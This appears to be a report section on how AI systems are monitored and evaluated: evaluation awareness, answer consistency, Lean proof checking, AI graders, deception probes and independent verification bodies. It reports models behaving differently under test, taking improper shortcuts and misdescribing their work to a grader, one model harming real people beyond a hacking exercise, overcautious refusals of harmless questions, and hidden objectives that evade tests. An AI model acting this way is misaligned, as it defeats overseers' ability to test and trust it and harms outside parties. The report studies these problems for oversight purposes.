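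UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

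A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic tried to measure how often this suspicion mattered by examining its models' internal activity during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

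Other studies disagree about the effect:

- Better when told: peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.
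- Worse in tests: Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description improved its results and a wrong one worsened them.
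- Little effect: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

A model can also cause harm during a test if it wrongly believes that the people it affects are simulated. In July 2026 AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, if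 asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

Testers could subtract 10 points if models always behaved 10 percentage points better under test, but they can't correct a bias that is sometimes favourable and sometimes not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

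Outcome records are much less vulnerable to this problem because they come from ordinary use, like the on-road exhaust measurements that exposed Volkswagen. A register of interval cancers, crashes or unpaid loans counts what happened to real people, regardless of whether the system classified the situation as a test. Test awareness therefore makes existing outcome records more valuable relative to existing test procedures. But outcome records reveal a failure only after somebody has been harmed. That may be tolerable for a small rise in bad loans, but not for a rare failure that could kill many people.

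### Average and consistent performance

Older tests often try each case once. This is reasonable for an ordinary credit-scoring model, which always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may answer differently each time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four. The four in each family tested the same skill but differed in details such as names or layout. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

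| Model | Right on one try | Same question right four times in a row | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

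Repeating the same question hardly lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score, because the model got nearly every question always right or always wrong. Changing a question's details revealed more than repeating it did. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually failed only one. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would miss the failure three times out of four.

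A test that tries each case once can still give a good estimate of the average error rate, but it can't show how the errors are distributed, which affects what a firm should do about them. Suppose two models each process 1,000 kinds of insurance claim and are right 98% of the time. The first always fails on the same 20 kinds, so the insurer can send those to a person. The second fails 2% of the time on every kind, so no kind is safe, but the insurer could catch many errors by running each claim twice and comparing the answers. Across the 18 models, the shortfall on the strictest measure came about equally from questions a model always got wrong and questions it sometimes got wrong.

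Finding occasional failures takes many repeats. If a model fails on a case one time in ten, a tester needs to run that case 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

These results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. The strictest measure would also be hard for people. The human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions they tried. At that accuracy, a person answering 16 such questions would get all of them right only about a fifth of the time, assuming the mistakes were unrelated.

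People and models struggle with different things. The human testers did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were much better at counting objects, which the models often got wrong. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, which means that the models tended to do worse where people did better. This is a problem for checks designed around human mistakes, because they don't normally test skills that adults are assumed to have, such as counting the pedestrians at a crossing during a driving test.

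### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics provides the strongest case that existing checks will keep working as AI becomes more capable. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in computer science relied on. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the computer program Lean had checked the proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

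The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver receives a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any set of answers satisfies them all. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. There were already faster methods than trying every set, but according to the hypothesis, even the best method would need time that grew exponentially with the number of variables.

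A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, no matter how brilliant or persuasive its author is. Lean dates from 2013, and its developers built it for human users, so it counts as existing infrastructure.

None of the three difficulties with general AI matters much here. Lean checks every step, so a long proof is as certain as a short one. Whether the model suspects it is being tested doesn't affect whether the steps follow. Consistency hardly matters either, because if a model fails 999 times and succeeds once, Lean rejects the failures and accepts the valid proof. In banking or medicine, each of those 999 failures could reach a customer or patient.

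What Lean can't confirm is that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that a fast method for 3-SAT exists, and compare these two statements:

- One program quickly solves puzzles of every size.
- For every size, there is a program that quickly solves puzzles of that size.

The first would refute the hypothesis. The second is true but trivial, because for any one size a program could store the answer to every possible puzzle. The statements differ mainly in word order, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either, so a person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that it is the intended one.

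This is much less work than checking a long proof, and a famous conjecture attracts plenty of expert readers, while a company's own specification may have only one. Outside mathematics, it is also harder to state what people want. A hospital could prove that its dosing program never exceeds the maximum dose in a table, but the proof would not show that the table is right for children or that a nurse had entered the correct weight.

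### Whether AI can supply the missing checks

Capable AI might also make a sector's existing testing and monitoring less important. If a model can write tests, review every output and build a monitoring system cheaply, a sector with no history of checking could catch up in months. Models could already do some of this, such as reading the robotaxi crash reports that the IIHS researchers went through by hand, or comparing thousands of medical notes with recordings of the visits.

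Kelly and colleagues relied on AI in this way. One model graded 58,752 answers. A second reviewed those marked as failures and classified only 3% of them as possibly acceptable.

Automated checkers can also catch problems that people miss. An automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. When peralice skimmed those runs, the model's explanations made the grader seem faulty, but a closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its solutions.

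But Kelly and colleagues' grader had reference answers, which took people a lot of work to make reliable. After removing questions that people found too hard, the researchers still had to discard 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers and similar faults. A sector without agreed answers can't give an AI grader anything comparable.

Without reference answers, a model checking another model's work has to rely on its own judgement, so it can miss errors that both models tend to make. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A checker that independently catches 90% of them leaves 10. But if the checker would make 50 of the same errors itself, it approves those 50 and catches 90% of the rest, which leaves 55. Adding more checkers with the same blind spots would still leave those 50.

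Catalini and colleagues did not measure how far models' blind spots overlap, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap is considerable. In question families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for an average of 61% of the wrong or missing answers, compared with the 43% expected by chance. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question but had little trouble with the other three.

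This shows that models fail on the same questions, but their wrong answers could still differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither study measured how often one model approves another's mistake, which a firm would need to know before replacing its human checkers.

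Models have difficulty where people do not, and vice versa, which suggests that a person and a model would make a better pair than two models. The German screening study also suggests this, since the software and the radiologists each caught cancers that the other missed.

AI can lower the labour cost of checking, but it can't make outcomes happen sooner, so a sector without outcome records would still have to wait to collect them. Cheap AI checkers therefore reduce the advantage of having many trained reviewers more than the advantage of having long outcome records.

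### What tests of behaviour can support

Besides a low error rate, policymakers increasingly want assurance that a model has no hidden objectives. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that no test of outputs can establish this. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that never had one, however many times the test is run. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic would not help, because it assumes that the system behaves in the test as it does in use.

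The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. According to the paper, tests of behaviour are often adequate for showing that a model has a particular ability, or that its bias or sensitivity to small changes stays within limits. Most existing checks in medicine and banking concern measurable errors of this kind, and they can remain useful as long as the system does a defined job. The argument matters more when a bank gives an agent wide authority over money, because the bank then needs to know what the agent will do in situations that no test included.

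For such cases, the paper recommends examining the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. It cites research in which simple statistical tools called linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Most alarms would still be false if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

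Outside evaluators generally lack the access to a model's internals that such methods require, and according to the paper, the methods are not yet mature enough to fill the gap by themselves. They were also not part of any sector's older infrastructure, so a hospital with excellent cancer records would have no advantage in using them.

### Independent verification organisations

Several US states have begun to create outside bodies that could supply some of what sectors lack. An independent verification organisation is a licensed group of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the new laws:

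| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2026 | Lets the state approve such organisations, but requires no company to use one |
| Connecticut | 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five organisations |
| Illinois | 2026 | Requires large AI developers to have yearly outside audits of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| Virginia | 2026 | Lets a state commission study whether the idea is workable |

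As introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments of large developers every six months, but it has not passed. Most of these plans concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The paper recommends that the organisations also examine everyday uses, such as hiring software. Its writers work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they may benefit if demand for it grows, but their point is reasonable because a finding about a model in general is little evidence of how a particular hospital uses it.

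Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Developers have limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time, according to the paper. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees', but disputes about publishing the findings soon followed.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. If a developer released a new version every month but had one assessed only every six months, five out of six versions would go unassessed.

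A verification organisation can provide a test procedure and people with the skill to use it, which would help sectors that have neither. It can't provide a record of past outcomes, and it can't stop a faulty system unless a law or contract gives it that power. If it found a serious fault in a medical device, the FDA could act using its existing powers. If it found that a consultancy's AI gave bad strategic advice, the consultancy could keep selling that advice because no regulator would be responsible for withdrawing the system.
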